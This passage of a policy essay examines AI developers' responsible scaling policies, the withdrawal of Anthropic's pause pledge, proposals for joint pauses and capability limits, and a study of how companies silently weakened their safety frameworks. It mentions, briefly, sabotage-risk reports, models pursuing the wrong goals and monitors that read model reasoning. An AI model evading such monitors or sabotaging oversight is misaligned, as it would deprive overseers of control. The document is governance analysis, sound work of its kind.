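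The disagreement about testing was more fundamental, because the scheme depends on noticing danger in time. Hubinger regarded capabilities evaluations as mostly solved in theory. Collman objected that a test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, since someone may later find a better way to draw out its abilities. Hubinger also thought that dangerous capabilities would rise together, so companies could measure whichever ones policymakers found most convincing. Another reader pointed out that companies would have a reason to suppress the tested abilities, which would then stop rising with the others.

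Anthropic's experience has supported Hubinger's argument less than he seemed to expect. In its 2026 review of the policy, quoted by a reader in the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's post, Anthropic said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic said it had applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution. The uncertainty still damaged Hubinger's larger plan, because it left Anthropic with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

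Wasil's last objection was that RSPs might displace stronger demands. He argued that a moratorium becomes a little less realistic each time a respected group calls it unrealistic. Critics could point to Amodei, who had recently called an indefinite or fixed-length pause an "extreme position" in a podcast interview about Anthropic's RSP. Hubinger said he was happy that people were making strong demands and only wanted them to be more concrete. Karnofsky expected governments with strong public support for regulation to treat industry standards as a minimum. Where that support was missing, he thought an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be much better than nothing.

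Karnofsky's answer works if political support does not depend on what the companies and their allies say. Wasil's point was that it does.

### Predictions that can fail

The defenders stated enough specific expectations that later events could count against them. Some were forecasts, and others were hopes or conditions for success. The last column shows how each bears on automated AI research.

| Expectation | Who held it in 2023 | What would count against it | Bearing on AI research |
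|---|---|---|---|
| Developers write the standards for the next danger level before they need them | Anthropic promised this; Christiano praised the promise | A model reaches a level for which its developer has not set standards | Direct, once a developer sets an AI research threshold |
| Rivals publish similar policies | METR hoped for more than one good policy within months | Rivals publish nothing, or leave out any duty to stop | Only if the copies cover AI research |
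| Governments make the policies compulsory | Hubinger made this a step in his plan; Christiano thought RSPs made it likelier | No law follows, or the law never requires anyone to stop | Only if the law covers AI research or internal use |
| A developer stops if it meets a threshold without the safeguards | Hubinger gave Anthropic a substantial chance of having to | The developer goes ahead, or changes the threshold or safeguards to avoid stopping | Direct, and probably the hardest case |

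Companies that never intended to stop could succeed at the first two, so success there would be little evidence that companies can be trusted to pause.

Setting a threshold for stronger safeguards is separate from specifying what those safeguards are. In early 2025 a reviewer of Hubinger's post complained that Anthropic had still not added requirements for AI Safety Level 4, the level above the protections it first used in May 2025. Hubinger later rejected the claim that the thresholds for that level were missing. He said that the RSP clearly specified one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and one for AI research, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it. That answers a complaint about thresholds, but a company could have a clear threshold for AI research and still not know what to do on reaching it.

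Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. That alone does not meet the third expectation in Hubinger's plan, because a government can make companies publish a safety framework without ever making them stop.

The fourth would be the best evidence of credibility, but the lack of a pause does not by itself show that a pledge failed. Christiano wrote that the goal was to avoid ever having to pause, and a company that finishes its safeguards in time keeps its pledge without pausing. To outsiders, a company that quietly lowers its standards looks much the same. To tell the two apart, they have to compare the company's conduct with the pledge's wording from before the company approached the threshold.

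Automated AI research ought to make this easier. In its founding statement, METR put AI that could automate AI research in the same class as AI that could cause human extinction. It expected adequate protection against either to be extraordinarily hard, perhaps requiring major advances in basic science, and suggested that an RSP might commit a company to an indefinite pause in such a case. If METR was right, a company could not expect to have the safeguards ready just by planning ahead, and would have to stop. A company that passes this point without stopping would need to show either that the science has advanced or that METR overestimated the danger.

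Hubinger's post did not discuss AI research separately. His final check applied to any model that might be capable of a takeover, and he thought one dangerous ability would warn of the others. A company that relied on this view might watch for models that help with weapons and miss when its models began to speed up their own development.

Mowshowitz reports that Oliver Habryka opened a prediction market on Hubinger's forecast that Anthropic might have to pause. By April 2026, the market probability was about zero.

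### How the defenders see it now

Hubinger has withdrawn much of his support for the plan. In the 2026 comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, Hubinger wrote that people "should downweight the theory of change of RSPs now". He said the plan had always depended heavily on governments turning the policies into regulation, and that this had become extremely unlikely. He thought the new RSP relied on transparency instead.

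Hubinger had given a similar answer in early 2025 to a reviewer of his post. The reviewer argued that voluntary RSPs were not pauses done right, although RSPs imposed by international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that he had emphasised government from the start. The body of the post supports this, since it includes government action as an explicit step. But the reviewer complained that the title suggested a stronger conclusion, and someone who remembered only the title would have come away with a claim about company promises that Hubinger's argument did not support.

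Hubinger has not withdrawn his statement that the original pause conditions were clear. He says he was describing the conditions the RSP set and never claimed that Anthropic would not change them. The bold sentence supports his claim about the wording. But Wasil had asked when Anthropic would actually pause, and that also depended on whether its leaders would keep the sentence once it became inconvenient.

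By 2026 Karnofsky was arguing against unilateral pause commitments, and he says he always expected the policies to work through governments. He concedes that some of the original hopes for them now look untenable, though he does not consider the matter settled. He thinks the lack of political will to slow AI is a stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause than against these policies.

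Others in the same discussion conceded more. One participant told a critic of RSPs that the critic's view had held up better, and planned to write about having been wrong. A METR employee thought the organisation's broad purpose had stayed the same, but would not be surprised if it had once put more emphasis on conditional commitments. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Bowman of Anthropic as saying of the prospects for policy and coordination, "We misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

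## The case that only joint or legally binding pauses can be believed

Hubinger's plan had companies pause first and governments follow. Others think nobody should expect a company to go first. If only the careful company pauses, its rivals carry on, and the first truly dangerous model may come from the company least worried about safety. A company that believes this has a reason to break its pledge even if it cares only about safety, and outsiders who know it believes this have little reason to trust the pledge.

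Joe Benton, who wrote in September 2026 that he had left an Anthropic safety team, said many safety researchers at AI companies feel caught in this way. Their employers can either stop and let less conscientious companies take their place, or continue and perhaps help cause enormous harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

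When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, it gave three reasons: its capability tests were ambiguous, as described above; politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth; and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that the old policy implied for its highest levels.

On that last point, Anthropic cited a RAND report about protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to run it. RAND's top security standard is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND called this standard "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

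The RAND finding is the strongest of these reasons because it does not rest on Anthropic's own judgement. But if companies need the government's help to reach the standard, an agreement among them would not make it achievable either. A joint pause could still give them time to work on security without losing ground to each other.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his reasons in an accompanying post. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the highest thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the safeguards ready by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or something equally drastic. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do this alone. The company could not prove the danger, so it would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. It would also lose influence, since the leading company is in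 the best position to propose ending the race.

Karnofsky also thought that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. The company would have to stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the top thresholds, so people felt strong pressure to conclude that the model hadn't, or that the safeguards were good enough. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His account of the pressure is more believable because it is awkward for a company that assesses itself to admit. But it is a weaker argument for joint pauses, since a company that had to stop under a treaty would still lose sales and feel much of the same pressure.

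Karnofsky has little hope of a joint pause. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He would not want Anthropic to press on with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked possible, but he would not commit the company to a pause in advance. He thinks a lone pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts he could define them well enough to make a promise.

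### From a call for coordination to a number

In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown that developers could verify. Three months later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress would "still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

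The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* lists several forms those agreements could take, in order of difficulty. Governments might ban plainly dangerous uses, test models together before release, or limit the speed of self-improvement. Amodei put a general slowdown or pause last and thought it unlikely to happen soon, because countries would struggle to verify it and might break the agreement.

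Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a level of capability that they will not pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he proposed measuring that level with perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, together with other tests.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the *N* tokens that really came next had received the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

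$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would score zero on OpenAI's test. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability is about 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

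Developers would not go beyond an agreed score until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, and he named nobody to check the scores. OpenAI measured the scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

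Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.80 on tokens that average four characters, and another scores 0.66 on tokens that average three. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks better, but it is worse per character, at 0.22 against 0.20. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and dividing the text the same way. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, called this a special case and suggested measuring per byte in future.

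A bigger weakness is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to restrain OpenAI during those years. Any agreement would need other tests, which companies would also have to agree on.

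On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. One would limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, even if its developers align it perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The other would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

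OpenAI gives no score for that threshold, and the post does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do, as InfoCom notes. Altman called the limit a "high-level idea" and said the details would "matter a lot" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). OpenAI was more specific about inspection three years earlier, when its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. Under that suggestion, an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate would back the cap and could inspect systems and require audits.

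### A waiting period set by law

Amodei's proposal of the same day is easier to turn into a statute. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The wait would begin when training ends, so nobody would have to prove that the model is dangerous. This avoids the ambiguity of Anthropic's own thresholds. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay.

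If each model had to wait 60 days before building its successor, there could be at most about six generations a year, even if research and training took no time. The maximum would be about four with a 90-day wait, and 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself. The rule doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and older models could keep doing research during the wait. The wait also ends whether or not testers are satisfied, unless the agency extends it. Pachocki's limit, by contrast, restricts how capable a model may be and stays in place until developers meet the milestone.

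Someone would have to inspect a company's records to see what its newest model had been doing. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that one of the five principles in Amodei's legislative plan provides for this access through embedded evaluators. Congress would still have to decide which models count as frontier models and where safety research ends and capability research begins, and set a penalty high enough to matter to companies of this size.

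### Waiting for the others

A promise that depends on rivals may never take effect. If five companies each promise to stop once the other four have stopped, all five can keep their promises without ever pausing. A common starting date would solve that problem, but each company would still need to know that the others had stopped. Karnofsky objected to tying Anthropic's promises to its rivals' conduct partly because it is so hard to know what models the rivals are using internally or how well they protect them.

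Companies can also recommend a joint slowdown without planning to slow down themselves. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. Sincere companies would do the same as insincere ones if each were waiting for the others to slow down, so the releases alone don't show whether the companies are sincere.

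Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suggests a better test, which is to ask Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. A yes would mean that rivals are the real obstacle, and that a reliable agreement could change what Anthropic does. Such an agreement would remove Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might get ahead. But Mowshowitz says Amodei also relies on AI's benefits and on his belief that companies can build it safely, and those objections would remain even under a perfect treaty.

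Companies sometimes act alone. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Altman wrote in September that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting to reassure the public, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He added that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping. These cases show that a leading company can withstand a limited halt on its own, but they are poor evidence about the kind of halt Karnofsky feared, which might last years.

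### How much time a lead buys

The claim that a lone pause is useless depends on how far ahead the company is and how quickly its rivals advance while it waits. Let *L* be the lead, measured in months of a rival's normal progress, and *s* the rival's speed during the pause, where 1 is its normal speed. The rival catches up after

$$T=\frac{L}{s}$$

months. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz reports. He put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. The table takes three months for the first case, and its speeds are only illustrations.

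| Lead at the start of the pause | Rival at half speed | Rival at normal speed | Rival at one and a half times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, over another American company | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 6 months, over Chinese developers | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 12 months, over Chinese developers | 24 months | 12 months | 8 months |

Karnofsky worries that a pause would help rivals recruit and raise money, which supports the right-hand column. Mowshowitz's view of China supports the left-hand column. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, particularly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further itself. Followers who learn from the leader's models would also have less to learn from if the leader paused.

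At normal speed, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Google did not wait. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. If all the leading American companies paused together, they could stop for longer, because they would then only need to stay ahead of China. So a handful of companies might gain months by coordinating, even without an agreement with Beijing. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but by his estimate of the lead, an American pause would be unlikely to provide that much time unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

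Losing the lead also matters less if the company that takes it is equally careful. The company that paused loses money and influence, but the world does not become much more dangerous. The safety argument against a lone pause therefore holds only if rivals really are more reckless, which competitors find easy to believe about each other.

### Promises that each side can check

Game theorists also call the stag hunt an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate if assured that the other will. The earlier example shows how much assurance a player needs. Rabbits paid 8 or 7, a shared stag 9 and a lone stag hunt nothing. If *q* is the chance that the partner hunts stag, joining the hunt is worthwhile when

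$$9q \ge 8q+7(1-q)$$

which means that *q* must be at least 7/8, or about 88%. With four partners who must all turn up, and who decide independently, the hunter needs to be about 97% sure of each one. A company might sincerely prefer a joint pause and still refuse to go first.

Inspection makes each side more confident that the other has stopped. It also reduces the loss if the other has not, because a company that discovers cheating early can resume work. If early warning raises the lone stag hunter's payoff from 0 to 5, the confidence each hunter needs that the other will cooperate falls from 88% to 67%. A company can still promise to pause only if the other does, but with inspection that promise has a realistic chance of taking effect.

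Even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as the sceptics believe, inspection can make conditional promises work when the pause lasts long enough. In the earlier example of two partners at work, a partner who slacks alone gains 1, but if both slack, each loses 1. Suppose they choose each month for a year whether to slack, and the honest partner starts slacking too once they discover the cheating. If discovery takes three months, the cheat gains 3 and then loses 9. If it takes seven, the cheat gains 7 and loses only 5. When both know when the arrangement ends, they may also cheat in the last few months, when too little time is left to respond.

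Automated AI research makes late discovery more dangerous than one would guess from these figures, because a few hidden months of faster research might produce a lead that the honest company can never close. This is why Amodei expects voluntary coordination to go better with permanent evaluators inside each company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. Mowshowitz says the companies have not given the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who cannot see the newest training runs could not assure a rival that those runs had stopped.

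Inspection won't persuade a company to pause if it would rather race whatever the others do. Only a penalty can change its decision. This is the strongest reason for a law, and Karnofsky's belief that such companies exist makes it more pressing.

A law has problems too. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan and fears that incumbents would write the rules to keep others out. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a reluctant company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its RSP.

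Legislation may also arrive too late. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly, so he wants companies to agree on standards while legislators work. Once a law exists, the government faces the same temptation as the companies to break its commitment. It might promise a 90-day wait and then shorten it when a Chinese model catches up, much as the government in Kydland and Prescott's example builds the dams it had ruled out. Congress could require two years' notice of any change, as Kydland and Prescott recommended for economic policy, but a later Congress could repeal that requirement.

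## Whether the pledges have survived revision

A company can change its pledge far more easily than Congress can repeal a law. If pause pledges are time-inconsistent, we would expect companies to loosen them as the moment to pause approaches. Anthropic has published nine versions of its RSP since September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several others have revised their frameworks at least once, so we can compare their early promises with their later ones.

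### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic promised in version 1.0, in the bold sentence that Hubinger cited, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 2.0, from October 2024, gave the company more discretion. If a model needed the Level 3 protections and they were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve faster or simpler measures if these gave the same level of assurance. In *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

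The promise did not disappear in 2024, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2 both open with a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without safeguards. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would compare each model in training with the one that had needed Level 3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, the company would "pause training until we have implemented" that security. It also promised to prepare its staff for such pauses. Anthropic described versions 2.1 and 2.2 as minor revisions, so version 2.0 probably contained the same rule. If so, Zhu's example makes the 2024 revision look more drastic than it was.

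Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic switched on the Level 3 protections. It changed a footnote about which attackers the security standard had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under pressure from a state. The company therefore narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, although the change was small and Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit.

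Version 3.0 removed the pause in training, along with a promise to delete a model's weights in certain security cases. Anthropic replaced both with the duty to delay only while it has a significant lead. It announced the changes openly, in an account of more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Under version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tested models for general autonomy, using tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 included a threshold for AI research, which version 2.1 split in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The upper level, AI R&D-5, required the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms.

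At AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to make what it called an affirmative case, identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

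Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4. Williams and Freund point out that this also ended the duty to produce an affirmative case. Anthropic still recommends a similar argument to the whole industry.

The threshold that remained was a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic meant twice the progress or researchers who were twice as productive. Five weeks later, version 3.1 specified twice the progress. This is probably the harder condition to meet, because doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress. In one of Anthropic's examples, effective scale normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

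Version 3.4, from July 2026, gives two ways to reach the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, and further acceleration must seem likely.

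Because expected progress counts toward the threshold, Anthropic could announce in November that it had met the threshold based on a forecast. A company that only wanted to keep the threshold out of reach would be unlikely to have chosen this wording. But by then, Anthropic no longer had to stop at the threshold unless it was clearly ahead, so it had less to lose by admitting that it had got there.

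| Version | Promise to pause | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause or delay whenever safety procedures fall behind | Tests of general autonomy |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Reduce interim risk promptly; stopgap measures allowed | A threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | General commitment not to train or deploy without safeguards | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatic acceleration |
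| 2.2, May 2025 | Pause training until Level 3 security is ready | Same two levels |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay only while it has a significant lead | One level: two years of progress in one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same, with a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Same, now clearly about progress rather than productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Same | Replacing all researchers, or doubled progress observed or expected |

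Version 3.0 also changed how often Anthropic must assess its models. The older policy required a comprehensive assessment when effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of other improvements. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months.

Under the old rule, the deadline came after six months or a fourfold gain in effective scale, whichever was sooner, so faster research could bring it forward. If effective scale grew ninefold a year, a fourfold gain would take about seven and a half months, and the six-month limit would come first. If it grew 81-fold a year, a fourfold gain would take less than four months. Under the new rule, Anthropic could still wait six months at that faster rate, by which time effective scale would have grown ninefold. But it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable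 than those it has already analysed. According to Zhu, Anthropic announced the new schedule but did not say that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Zhu counts 42 material changes between OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, and its second, from April 2025. OpenAI weakened or removed 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten. In 2023 it promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, but the 2025 framework leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, a model made by fine-tuning or compressing another model that is below the High level will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

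OpenAI's list of twelve changes includes neither of these, although it includes a new clause about competitors. OpenAI kept its duty to halt at the Critical level, but outsiders now have less assurance that they will know when that duty applies.

Google DeepMind changed the definition of its research threshold in September 2025, announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Under version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the first level if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially "(e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 requires that the model has been used in this way, and compares the pace of progress with "historical rates" instead.

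Zhu points out the missing figure, but it was only an example, and the removal of the word "can" may matter more. Under the earlier wording, a test could show that a model had reached the threshold before anyone used it for research. Read literally, the later wording requires that someone has already used the model to speed up AI development, so any safeguards tied to the threshold would take effect after the acceleration had begun.

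### How much of the change companies disclosed

These examples could be unrepresentative, so Zhu tried to count every change. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 old and new commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Four of the pairs came from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the Korean company Naver.

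Zhu defined a commitment broadly, as any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. Zhu then recorded whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each commitment in the next version. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strongly the text obliged them, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

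Zhu then checked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, without comparing the two texts. Meta disclosed in its change log that it had changed its response to high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted the change as announced. Microsoft moved reviews of its framework from every six months to at least every twelve months, but reported only that it was "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu called that partially announced, because readers learned what had changed but not in which direction. Zhu classed OpenAI's dropped promise of outside access as a silent change.

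xAI published no account of its revisions, which left eight pairs with 392 material changes. On the strict reading, which counts partial announcements as silent, companies failed to disclose 252 of them, or 64%. On the lenient reading, which counts only changes that the account does not identify at all, the figure is 118, or 30%. For the remaining 34%, companies named the kind of commitment they had changed and left readers to find the details.

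Longer accounts of revisions were not much more complete. Accounts that listed more separate changes left out a smaller share of the material changes, and this share was less closely related to word count. Anthropic's long account of version 3.0 still left out 58 of 86 material changes on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. One of the 27 was the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

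Zhu tested how useful a redline is on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic described two minor clarifications, but Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the commitments. The redline showed all five, although it did not always show whether a change strengthened or weakened a commitment.

Across all twelve pairs, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that they materially changed. Zhu left 173 new commitments out of that calculation. With those included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

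On the strict reading, companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings: they did not disclose 70% of weakenings, against 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore seem to mention the subject of a weakening about as often as the subject of a strengthening, but are less likely to make clear that they have weakened anything. Zhu does not infer that this is deliberate, since the people who write change logs may be keener to describe what they have added.

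The coding is the study's weakest point. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu, who had designed the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test, settled the disputed cases. Other runs and other Claude models then checked the results, but no second person did. The models agreed well on which changes were material. On whether a company had announced a change, two of them scored about 0.6 for agreement with Zhu's codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also one of the companies in the study.

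The lenient rate also depends heavily on how coders treat vague announcements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section of the framework instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. Eight pairs are too few to show which kind of account works best. Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. I trust the finding that companies' accounts leave out a lot, but I would treat the exact percentages with caution.

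### Incentives, learning and the right to revise

Anthropic's critics and defenders agree on most of the history of version 3.0 but disagree about what it means. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, though he accepts that it had technically reserved the right to do so. Karnofsky sees the rewrite as a natural extension of a policy that Anthropic had always called a living document.

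Anthropic did follow its own procedure for changes, which was already in version 2.0, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison with the first policy. But having the right to revise a policy doesn't explain why a company revised it, or settle what the company had led people to expect. Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who defended the new version, conceded that much of version 1.0 and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

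It is harder to tell whether Anthropic revised its early rules because it had learned they were bad or because they were about to become burdensome. If it was learning, we would expect it to tighten rules that had proved too loose as well as relax those that had proved too strict, whether or not a pause was near. It might also redraw an unclear threshold without changing the consequence of reaching it. If incentives were decisive, we would expect the most burdensome duties to weaken most, shortly before they applied.

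Thomas favours the first explanation. He says that setting precise thresholds years in advance proved extremely hard, and that staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. That was more than a year before its release, which makes a last-minute panic less likely. The timing also means that Anthropic twice republished its commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards while some of its staff were discussing a very different policy, though Thomas says there was no formal decision at that stage.

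Earlier revisions reflect some lessons from experience. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the deadline to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. The extension may have improved the tests, but it was much longer than a three-day delay required.

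People disagreed even then about whether the policy had become looser. In the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic objected that employees would now design tests as they went along, and that a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy would make the decision. Another participant replied that the first version had not fully specified any tests either. Dropping a vague rule may therefore weaken a policy less than the change in wording suggests.

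Learning is a weaker explanation for version 3.0. Ambiguous tests gave Anthropic a reason to rewrite the AI research threshold, but it could have done that and kept the duty to pause. The new threshold was not much clearer either, since Anthropic had to explain it five weeks later and revised it again in July. By Zhu's count, version 3.0 weakened, removed or relocated 56 existing commitments and strengthened only four, though it also added 26 new ones.

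Anthropic kept the Level 3 protections, which it had already built, and gave up its commitment to stronger security that it had not yet built. Keeping the protections took little extra effort, while meeting the commitment might have required a long pause. Both explanations fit this choice, since Anthropic had also learned that Level 3 was feasible, but Kydland and Prescott would have predicted it.

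Evidence from other companies is less clear. Zhu did not measure how close each company was to a threshold, but the revisions can be put in order. The table covers companies whose frameworks include automated AI research.

| Later version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent on the strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
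| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

Companies seem to weaken their frameworks whether or not a threshold is close. OpenAI weakened almost everything it changed in April 2025, more than a year before Astra approached the Critical level for hacking. xAI, whose framework had no AI research threshold as of December 2025, weakened 24 existing commitments and strengthened ten in its June 2026 revision. Weakening also does not seem to have simply increased as models approached automated research, since Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in April 2026, when its models were presumably at their most capable.

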